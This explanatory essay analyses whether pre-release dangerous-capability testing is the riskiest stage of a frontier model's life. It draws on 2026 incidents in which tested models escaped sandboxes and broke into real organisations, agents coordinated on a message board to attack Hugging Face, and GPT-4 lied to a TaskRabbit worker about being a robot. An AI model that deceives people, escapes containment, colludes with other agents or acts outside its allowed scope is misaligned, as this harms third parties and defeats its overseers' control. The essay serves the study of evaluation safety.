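# Is Pre-Release Testing the Riskiest Stage of an AI Model's Life?

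## How a frontier model is tested before release, and where the worry comes from

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current AI can do, the company and outside evaluators test how much harm it could cause. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real systems outside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes how an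 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all measuring hacking ability, and all had switched off some of the protections that apply to ordinary users. The incidents strengthened an older suspicion that the testing meant to make release safe is itself the riskiest stage of a model's life.

### From pretraining to withdrawal

A developer first pretrains a language model by having it predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs to make them more likely. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, people judged the model's answers and training pushed it toward the ones they preferred,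 according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train agents, models that run in a loop with tools and can act over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent runs programs and edits files during training, so it acts on computers before anyone outside the company has used it.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI built automatic tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice partly to compare GPT-4's checkpoints as training went on. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more demanding practice, in which developers test for extreme dangers at regular intervals and are ready to pause training if the results look bad.

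Once a model is good enough to be useful, its developer may use it internally to write code and help with research. This can start before the formal tests of dangerous capabilities, which the developer's own staff and outsiders carry out. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and law. In 2026, outside testers often work under tighter limits. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection, shared with other testers, that limits how much they can run.

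Next, the developer may give a few selected users access to the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in this way in April 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Developers then release most models to the public and eventually withdraw them from service. Withdrawal ends misuse through the product, but a thief could still take the stored weights, as the independent evaluator METR points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

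In practice, internal use and outside testing can happen at the same time, and testing continues after release. OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face break-in, which Willison quotes, lists GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model". Other models never reach the public, so the term "pre-release testing" fits them only loosely. A research model that OpenAI had built only for internal use was behind most of the break-in, and one of the models in Anthropic's July report was a prototype with no planned general release.

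### What a dangerous-capability evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as hacking or helping to make a weapon. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "alignment evaluations" for separate tests of whether the model would use such abilities harmfully. As a cautious rule of thumb, they say developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends.

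Hacking tests often take the form of a capture-the-flag task. The model receives a fictional scenario; in one that Anthropic describes, it played an employee of a made-up company who attacks that company's internal systems. The testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on another machine on the network, and the model has to break into that machine and retrieve the text by any method it chooses. It might look for machines that respond, try a weak password on one of them, and use the files it finds there to get further. These tasks are easy to score because the text that comes back either matches the flag or doesn't, and testers can combine the results from a batch of tasks into one score. Anthropic's first tests of this kind, in February 2025, used 40 tasks. To run such a test, the tester has to instruct the model to attack something.

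All this should happen inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI uses virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out the actions the model chooses but restrict what code it can run, and it disables internet access for some tasks. The sandbox is one part of containment, which covers all the barriers between the system being tested and the outside world. Testers do not always cut the sandbox off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in the incidents from the company's July report got online through a misconfiguration, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

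A model that fails a task at first may succeed with a better prompt, more computing time, extra tools or further training. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. Testers can never be sure they have succeeded, since somebody may later find a technique they missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore advises reading test results as lower bounds on a model's ability and leaving a margin of safety.

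Refusals interfere with such a measurement. Safeguards are everything that keeps a model from causing harm in use: training to refuse, instructions, monitoring, limits on access, and classifiers, which are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden ones. Testers remove some or most of these, depending on the test. The most extreme case is the helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow requests but not trained to refuse harmful ones. The models in Anthropic's July report ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. OpenAI had similarly studied an early version of GPT-4 alongside the launch version, because the early one showed what the risks were with few protections in place.

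### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

The worry about the tests themselves goes back at least to GPT-4. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing before acting (its chain of thought) and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust when run on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for calling a language model.

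ARC broke the goal into smaller tasks, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. GPT-4 had to run a phishing attack (a fraud by deceptive message) against a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, hide its traces on the current one, and hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

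People helped the model more than the story suggests. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview about the tests she led, Beth Barnes explained that the team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser and followed its instructions on where to click. Sometimes a person also picked the most promising of several options the model produced, or corrected its fabrications to see whether a deeper failure of reasoning remained. Barnes said ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples, so the team removed by hand the errors they expected fine-tuning to remove. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on the episode, also stresses how much people helped.

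Even with this help, GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC never had the final version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test that version and fine-tune it.

Some readers of OpenAI's report objected to the experiment. They said ARC had given a model of unknown ability the means to escape and a member of the public to deceive, and that nobody would treat a newly discovered pathogen that way. Others replied that ARC had watched GPT-4 far more closely than anyone would after release, and that the realistic alternative was to release it without checking whether it could replicate itself. The set-up limited the danger somewhat. According to Barnes, the model's weights were on a different server from the program, so a copy of the program would still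 have had to call that server for its answers, unless it had switched to an open-source model.

Barnes's interviewer, from the magazine *Asterisk*, made the related point that prompting or training models to seek power makes them more dangerous, which is fine with GPT-4 but might not be with its successors. Barnes agreed that this was a real problem. Her group was forming a safety oversight board, and staff would have to justify experiments to it before running them. She also thought a test would add little risk if others were already taking similar risks with the same models. But in some cases her team might be "the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness", and there she preferred harmless stand-ins. For example, to study whether a developer could train hidden scheming out of a model, researchers could teach the model to hide snide remarks instead.

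The team's next experiments followed stricter rules, which had not applied to the TaskRabbit exchange. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called the abilities in question "autonomous replication and adaptation", which they defined as acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges in the wild. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* describes the rules for those runs. A person supervised every run and had instructions to stop it if the agent was about to deal with someone who had not consented, or to do anything illegal or unethical. In the phishing task, the experimenter played the victim. A person approved every action on the web, though experimenters sometimes let several routine steps elsewhere go through together.

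ARC Evals conceded that an agent with enough awareness of its situation might get around such supervision by disguising a harmful action as an innocent one. The team judged from the evaluations themselves that the agents of the day could not do this. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the team had to rely on the supervision before it had the results used to justify it. The circularity was probably harmless with agents as weak as those of 2023, but ARC Evals expected that this might change as models improved.

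### The hazards of evaluating

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities described the concern more systematically, listing four hazards of evaluation.

Evaluators may spread dangerous capabilities by publishing results, test datasets or elicitation techniques, or by training dangerous models for study. When such training amounts to original research, it has been compared to gain-of-function work in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties. Techniques have already spread through publication. According to ARC Evals, the author of Auto-GPT, a program for running language models as agents, said that the published description of ARC's GPT-4 tests had inspired him. Shared results may also push competitors to rush their own releases, and developers may train models to pass the tests, which makes them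 only superficially safe.

The remaining hazard is harm during the evaluation itself. Evaluators often expose a model to the outside world, as ARC did with the TaskRabbit worker. The paper warns that, in the extreme case, a poorly managed test for self-proliferation "could end in actual proliferation". It also mentions distress to crowdworkers, a more ordinary harm, and asks evaluators to set up safety protocols where necessary. The warning takes up one paragraph, and the paper treats evaluation as indispensable. It also describes release as a large increase in a model's exposure to the world, and therefore in possible risk, so it gives little support to the idea that testing is the riskiest stage.

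METR argued in January 2025 that models can endanger the public before release. By July 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, had gone further. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quoted. He thinks a smart misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, will already cause harm in training or in internal tests.

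### The argument, premise by premise

Hobbhahn's claim covers training as well as testing. The argument about testing alone has five premises:

1. **Nobody yet knows the model's capabilities.** Anthropic gives this as the very reason for testing before release. Testers therefore have to choose their precautions before they have the results.
2. **Testers elicit as much as they can.** With extra tools, computing time or training, the model under test may be more capable than the one the public will use.
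3. **Safeguards are off, at least in part.** Requests and actions that the released product would block go through.
4. **The test setting can itself encourage harmful acts.** A capture-the-flag task calls for an attack, and the prompt may present everything within reach as a simulation.
5. **Containment can fail.** Someone may misconfigure a network, the model may find a flaw in a barrier, or the testers may have left a connection open deliberately.

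Therefore, the argument concludes, risk is concentrated in the testing stage.

Testers unavoidably know little about a new model, but they choose the elicitation methods, disabled safeguards and task wording to measure it accurately. They could choose otherwise if they accepted less accurate results. Safety depends mostly on containment, because if it held every time, the other conditions would produce little worse than an alarming transcript.

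Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises describe only testing, while the conclusion compares testing with the other stages of a model's life. A test has a limited number of runs, and a popular model has millions of users. The argument must also assume that no other stage combines the conditions in the premises to the same degree, and that this combination matters more than the difference in scale.

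## What "riskiest" can mean, and what the published rates show

The claim that testing is the riskiest stage could mean that a single run of the model is most likely to cause harm then (per run), or that harm is more likely on a day of testing than on a day of any other stage (per day). It could also mean that testing accounts for the largest share of the harm expected over the model's life (lifetime), or that the worst thing the model might ever do would happen during testing (worst case). Testing can be a model's riskiest stage on one of these readings and not on another.

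Two multiplications connect most of them:

expected incidents = number of runs × chance of an incident per run

expected harm = expected incidents × average severity

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction until the model stops. Judging which stage is riskiest per run requires only the chance in the first line, but judging which is riskiest over the model's lifetime requires every term for every stage. The example below is invented, and its severity figures are in arbitrary units.

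| | Testing | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Length of stage | 20 days | 500 days |
| Chance of an incident per run | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected incidents | 10 | 100 |
| Expected incidents per day | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average severity | 2 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 100 |
| Worst plausible incident | 1,000 | 300 |

In this example, testing is a thousand times as dangerous per run as release. It also produces more incidents per day and has a more severe worst case, but it contributes only a sixth of the expected harm. If the product became ten times as popular, release would produce two incidents a day and overtake testing on that measure too, without any change to the model or the tests.

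The argument that testing concentrates risk is mainly about the chance that any one run goes wrong. Missing safeguards and a prompt that calls for an attack raise that chance, but they don't affect the number of runs. Some of the alarm since July 2026 is about the worst case instead. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, called it "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She was judging how bad the next such event could be, and a low rate of incidents would not refute that judgement.

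People who think release matters more usually reason about lifetime totals, as Shevlane and colleagues did when they described release as a large increase in exposure. AISI also appeals to the total when it defends testing as a way to bring out dangerous behaviour before more capable models are widely available. On that view, testing risks some harm to prevent more harm later, and a fair lifetime account would count the prevented harm in testing's favour.

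### The published rates

Published numbers exist only for the per-run reading, and they differ greatly. AISI ran seven models on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs. Ten of the runs (8.2%) included out-of-scope actions, meaning acts against systems or people that the test was not meant to touch. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4%.

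Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, about 1 in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

A third, much rougher rate comes from the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 used an improvised message board to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 3.5% of the agents took part.

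| Investigation | Runs with an incident | Runs in the count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic, first review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Wijk and colleagues | about 700 | tens of thousands | 3.5% at most |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted very different things, so the rates can't be used to compare how safely they test.

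Internet access is probably the largest difference. AISI gave its agents an open connection in every run. Given that connection and the disabled classifiers, Willison (2026) found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Anthropic's 141,006 runs met a looser condition, which was that Claude *could* have got online. If only one in a hundred of them had a live connection, the rate among those would be 1 in 235, and the gap between the two organisations would shrink from a factor of 1,900 to 19.

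The tasks differed too. AISI's challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. The effect of difficulty is easier to see in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before.

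The organisations also selected their runs differently. AISI was comparing two practice networks and gave 78 of its 122 runs to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the only models that strayed. Anthropic reviewed old logs, which contained whatever models and tasks it had happened to test. The choice of task alone can change the rate a lot. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. A chance per run therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and applying it to another set requires an argument that the two sets are alike.

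Finally, AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted break-ins. The most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed, so counting only break-ins might reduce AISI's count almost to zero and could reverse the comparison.

The rate also depends on which runs one chooses to include in the total. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and a scan of these in August found a fourth incident, which brought the number of affected runs to seven. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts came from work that gave the model no reason to attack anything. AISI's rate would also fall if more transcripts were counted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports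 that the institute had scanned around 40,000 of its older test transcripts for similar behaviour. If that scan found nothing, AISI's rate over everything it had examined would be about 1 in 4,000.

Measuring risk per day narrows the gap considerably. AISI's 10 runs fell within four days, while Anthropic's seven were spread from January to July, roughly one a month. AISI's daily rate was therefore about 70 times Anthropic's.

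### Runs that influenced one another

The interval around AISI's 8.2% assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. According to AISI, the 19 out-of-scope actions in those 10 runs clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

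Anthropic's six runs were also related. Four were repeats of one test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, so the six runs amount to three incidents. Anthropic now knows of four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Only runs in the partner's misconfigured environments were at risk, so the rate among those runs must be higher than 1 in 23,500.

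The clearest case is the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack had picked up quickly joined in. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face depended heavily on whether it had found the board.

Correlated runs carry less information than independent ones. If AISI's 122 runs were equivalent to only about 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 2.6% to 23%. The true adjustment is unknown, but the published interval is certainly too narrow.

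The formula for expected incidents still holds when runs are correlated, because averages add up regardless. But correlation changes how the incidents are distributed. Suppose each of 1,000 runs has a 1% chance of going wrong. If the runs are independent, about ten will go wrong, and very rarely more than twenty. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that none go wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but someone worried about the worst case should care a great deal which case applies.

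When agents can communicate, we also can't assume that the chance of harm per run stays fixed as runs are added. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Doubling the number of agents in such a test could therefore more than double the expected harm.

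### When release overtakes testing

Suppose that the safeguards on a released product cut the chance of an incident per run by a factor of 100, the size of reduction OpenAI found in preliminary experiments on hacking tasks. Release then produces more expected incidents than testing when

runs after release × (chance per test run ÷ 100) > test runs × chance per test run

The chance per test run appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so release is riskier overall only if it involves more than 100 times as many runs as testing. For Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, the break-even point is about 14.1 million runs after release. The enormous disagreement over the true rate doesn't affect the 100-fold threshold, which depends only on how much the safeguards reduce that rate.

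If a million people each gave a popular product's agent one task a week, the total would pass 14.1 million in the fifteenth week. The threshold for a single model should be lower, because those 141,006 test runs covered several models.

However, the calculation counts only comparable runs, and most ordinary use is nothing like a hacking test. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely unless someone has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If one ordinary run in a thousand resembled a test run and the rest carried no risk, the break-even point would rise to 14.1 billion ordinary runs. The million users would then need about 270 years to reach it, but a hundred million users would need less than three.

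The length of a run also matters. Anthropic's incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the worst of AISI's lasted 34.5 hours. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. A request that takes a few minutes should therefore count as much less than one test run. OpenAI writes in an account of its safety work on long-running models that an evaluation is most useful when its runs match real deployment in kind and length. It also reports that incidents led it to pause the internal deployment of a new model, which suggests that ordinary work carries some risk too.

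The hundredfold reduction is no more certain. It comes from hacking tasks, and safeguards might be more or less effective on other work. Some customers also get fewer safeguards. According to iTnews, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. These customers' runs may be similar to test runs. If the remaining safeguards made no difference, their use would match testing after 141,006 runs, not 14.1 million. The figure also excludes deliberate misuse. OpenAI measured how often a model strayed beyond its task, but some users of a released model will want it to attack someone.

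The threshold changes in proportion to how severe test incidents are relative to incidents after release. If the average test incident did ten times as much damage, release would need 141 million comparable runs to match the expected harm. Any such ratio is largely a guess, because nobody has published a set of incidents from ordinary use comparable to those from testing. AISI found no resulting harm, but it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, where human vigilance made the difference. In the worst of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

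The break-even calculation suggests that release produces more expected incidents than testing for a model with a very large number of users, unless ordinary runs are much safer than the hundredfold figure implies. For a model that only a small group uses, or one that never leaves the company, testing could easily account for most of the expected incidents.

### Incidents that nobody looked for

All these comparisons use incidents that somebody found, which depends on how hard people looked:

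incidents found = number of runs × chance of an incident per run × share of incidents that somebody detects

If investigators found 90% of the incidents in tests but only 1% of those in ordinary use, they would overestimate the per-run risk of testing relative to ordinary use by a factor of 90.

Testing has been searched much more thoroughly than customers' use. Anthropic searched its hacking tests because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In the wider search that followed, Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic lists material from sources such as its red team, evaluations and training environments, but does not mention customers' use. AISI sees "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but an equally thorough search outside testing would provide stronger evidence.

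Victims can detect some of the incidents that developers don't search for. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led OpenAI to the cause. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed anything. If the attacks on them had come through an ordinary customer's account, with no developer reviewing the logs afterwards, they might never have been discovered.

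Evaluators treat a release without major incidents as evidence of low risk. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. In January, an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. This does not contradict METR's statement, which was about public use. But the incident went unnoticed even though it was in the logs of a safety test, which are among the records a developer has most reason to read.

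## Nobody yet knows what the model can do

Testers have to build a sandbox before they know how strong it needs to be. That depends on what the model can do, and they are running the test to find that out. Anthropic says it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do. It also wrote in its July report that testing without the safeguards of its released models is safe only with appropriate containment. But nobody can be certain what containment is appropriate for a model of unknown ability. Biologists have the same problem with a new pathogen, which they handle under provisional containment until they know more.

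Testers know what the previous model could do and roughly how much better the new one should be, but the premise only requires that the new model might plausibly defeat their containment. Hacking tests carry this risk most directly, because a model that can break into a well-defended network may also be able to break out of a sandbox. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that was already open, then broke into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Knowing more about the models' abilities would have made little difference in Anthropic's case, because its mistake was about its network. The premise explains OpenAI's incident much better than Anthropic's.

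### How fast the answer changed in 2026

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and AISI built in a route for models to find. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

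Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it by May.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

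| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

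GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra cut those figures to 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The results therefore don't show that either model could stay undetected in a real company. They still show a large change in ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI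 had released only in July, failed every time.

An earlier comparison had also found a sharp increase, though not on every kind of task. In September, Irregular, the outside partner whose environments were involved in Anthropic's incidents, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. The two models were closer on short tasks. The newer one averaged 100% on network attacks, compared with 94% for the older one, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85%. They scored almost equally on evading detection. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That doesn't contradict AISI's result, since the targets and starting conditions differed, but someone who relied on Irregular's finding to choose a sandbox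 might have chosen one that was too weak.

Models with similar scores on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.9 to the power of 32). At 98%, it succeeds about 52% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement in reliability per step can turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds. Containment that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next. AISI has admitted that it was too slow to reconsider internet access in its own tests.

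### Can developers forecast the answer?

If developers could predict a model's abilities before testing it, they could choose the right containment in advance, and the case for calling testing the riskiest stage would be much weaker. They can estimate a model's overall error in predicting text before training, because it falls smoothly as they add computing power and data. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that individual capabilities can appear suddenly, so this kind of extrapolation can fail to predict them.

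Performance on particular tasks is sometimes predictable too. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less computing power to predict how often the model trained with the most would solve the problems in a benchmark. The forecasts were useful only if some of the other models had used at least about a hundredth of that model's computing power. A large developer could train models within that range, but such forecasts cover only pretraining. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from later stages, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power to produce an answer.

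Developers can also look for warning signs in checkpoints. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied how small language models learn to continue a repeated sequence. Before they can do this, they develop a component that attends to the previous token (a unit of text, often part of a word). In one family of models, the component was present after 1 billion tokens of training, but the ability was still absent. It had appeared by 21 billion, so anyone monitoring the component would have had advance notice. But researchers already knew which component mattered for this very simple skill. Breaking into a company network draws on many skills at once, so it would be much harder to know what to monitor.

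Rare behaviour is harder still to predict from a small sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the risk of bad outputs over much larger sets of prompts. For all eleven models compared, the forecast was too low for some of the larger sets. At worst, it was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest model in one family and 246 for the largest, so bigger models were not reliably easier to forecast. The experiment measured only one kind of bad output, and hacking might be different. Still, a developer who sees nothing alarming in a few dozen trial runs should not be very reassured about the next hundred thousand.

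Trend lines have predicted models' hacking ability poorly. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. This looked fairly solid, because leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say precisely by how much, because its test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

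Forecasts of overall AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* was another exception, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the real pace was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised this to about 75%.

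A tester who overestimates a model wastes some money and time on a stronger sandbox, while one who underestimates it may let it escape. It therefore makes sense to build containment for the upper end of a forecast rather than the middle. Forecasting this way weakens the premise that nobody yet knows what the model can do, but judging by the record of 2026, even the upper end may be too low.

### What remains unknown after release

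Test results are only lower bounds on a model's ability, so testing does not end ignorance about the model, though the premise also seems to assume it does. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Even GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is not conclusive, since AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

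Outside testers often lack the time to look further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and argues that such limits make testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra's median solve in the Zero Energy figures took nearly two days, so a tester with three days and a slow connection might have seen no successes.

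Good tests are also expensive to make. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible "hard mode" version of one hacking benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

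Ignorance of what a model can do can't by itself make testing the riskiest stage, because a released model may also have abilities that nobody has found, and millions of users may try methods that the testers never thought of.

### When a risky test is still worth running

Someone could accept the premise and still reply that skipping the test wouldn't make the model less capable. The developer still wouldn't know what the model can do, and the public would discover the ability instead. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who get access only after release may never measure the ability properly, because the product's safeguards hide what the model can do.

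Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much harm the test causes and how much it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers in arbitrary units of harm, that:

- a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and otherwise does no harm
- a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm if the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards, and 10 with stronger ones
- a test finds the ability in 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm
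- the developer uses stronger safeguards only if the test finds something

Without a test, the expected harm is 20% of 100, or 20 units. With a test, there is a 16% chance that the developer finds the ability and limits the harm to 10, and a 4% chance that the test misses it and the harm is 100. The expected harm is then 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 units from release, plus the harm from the test itself.
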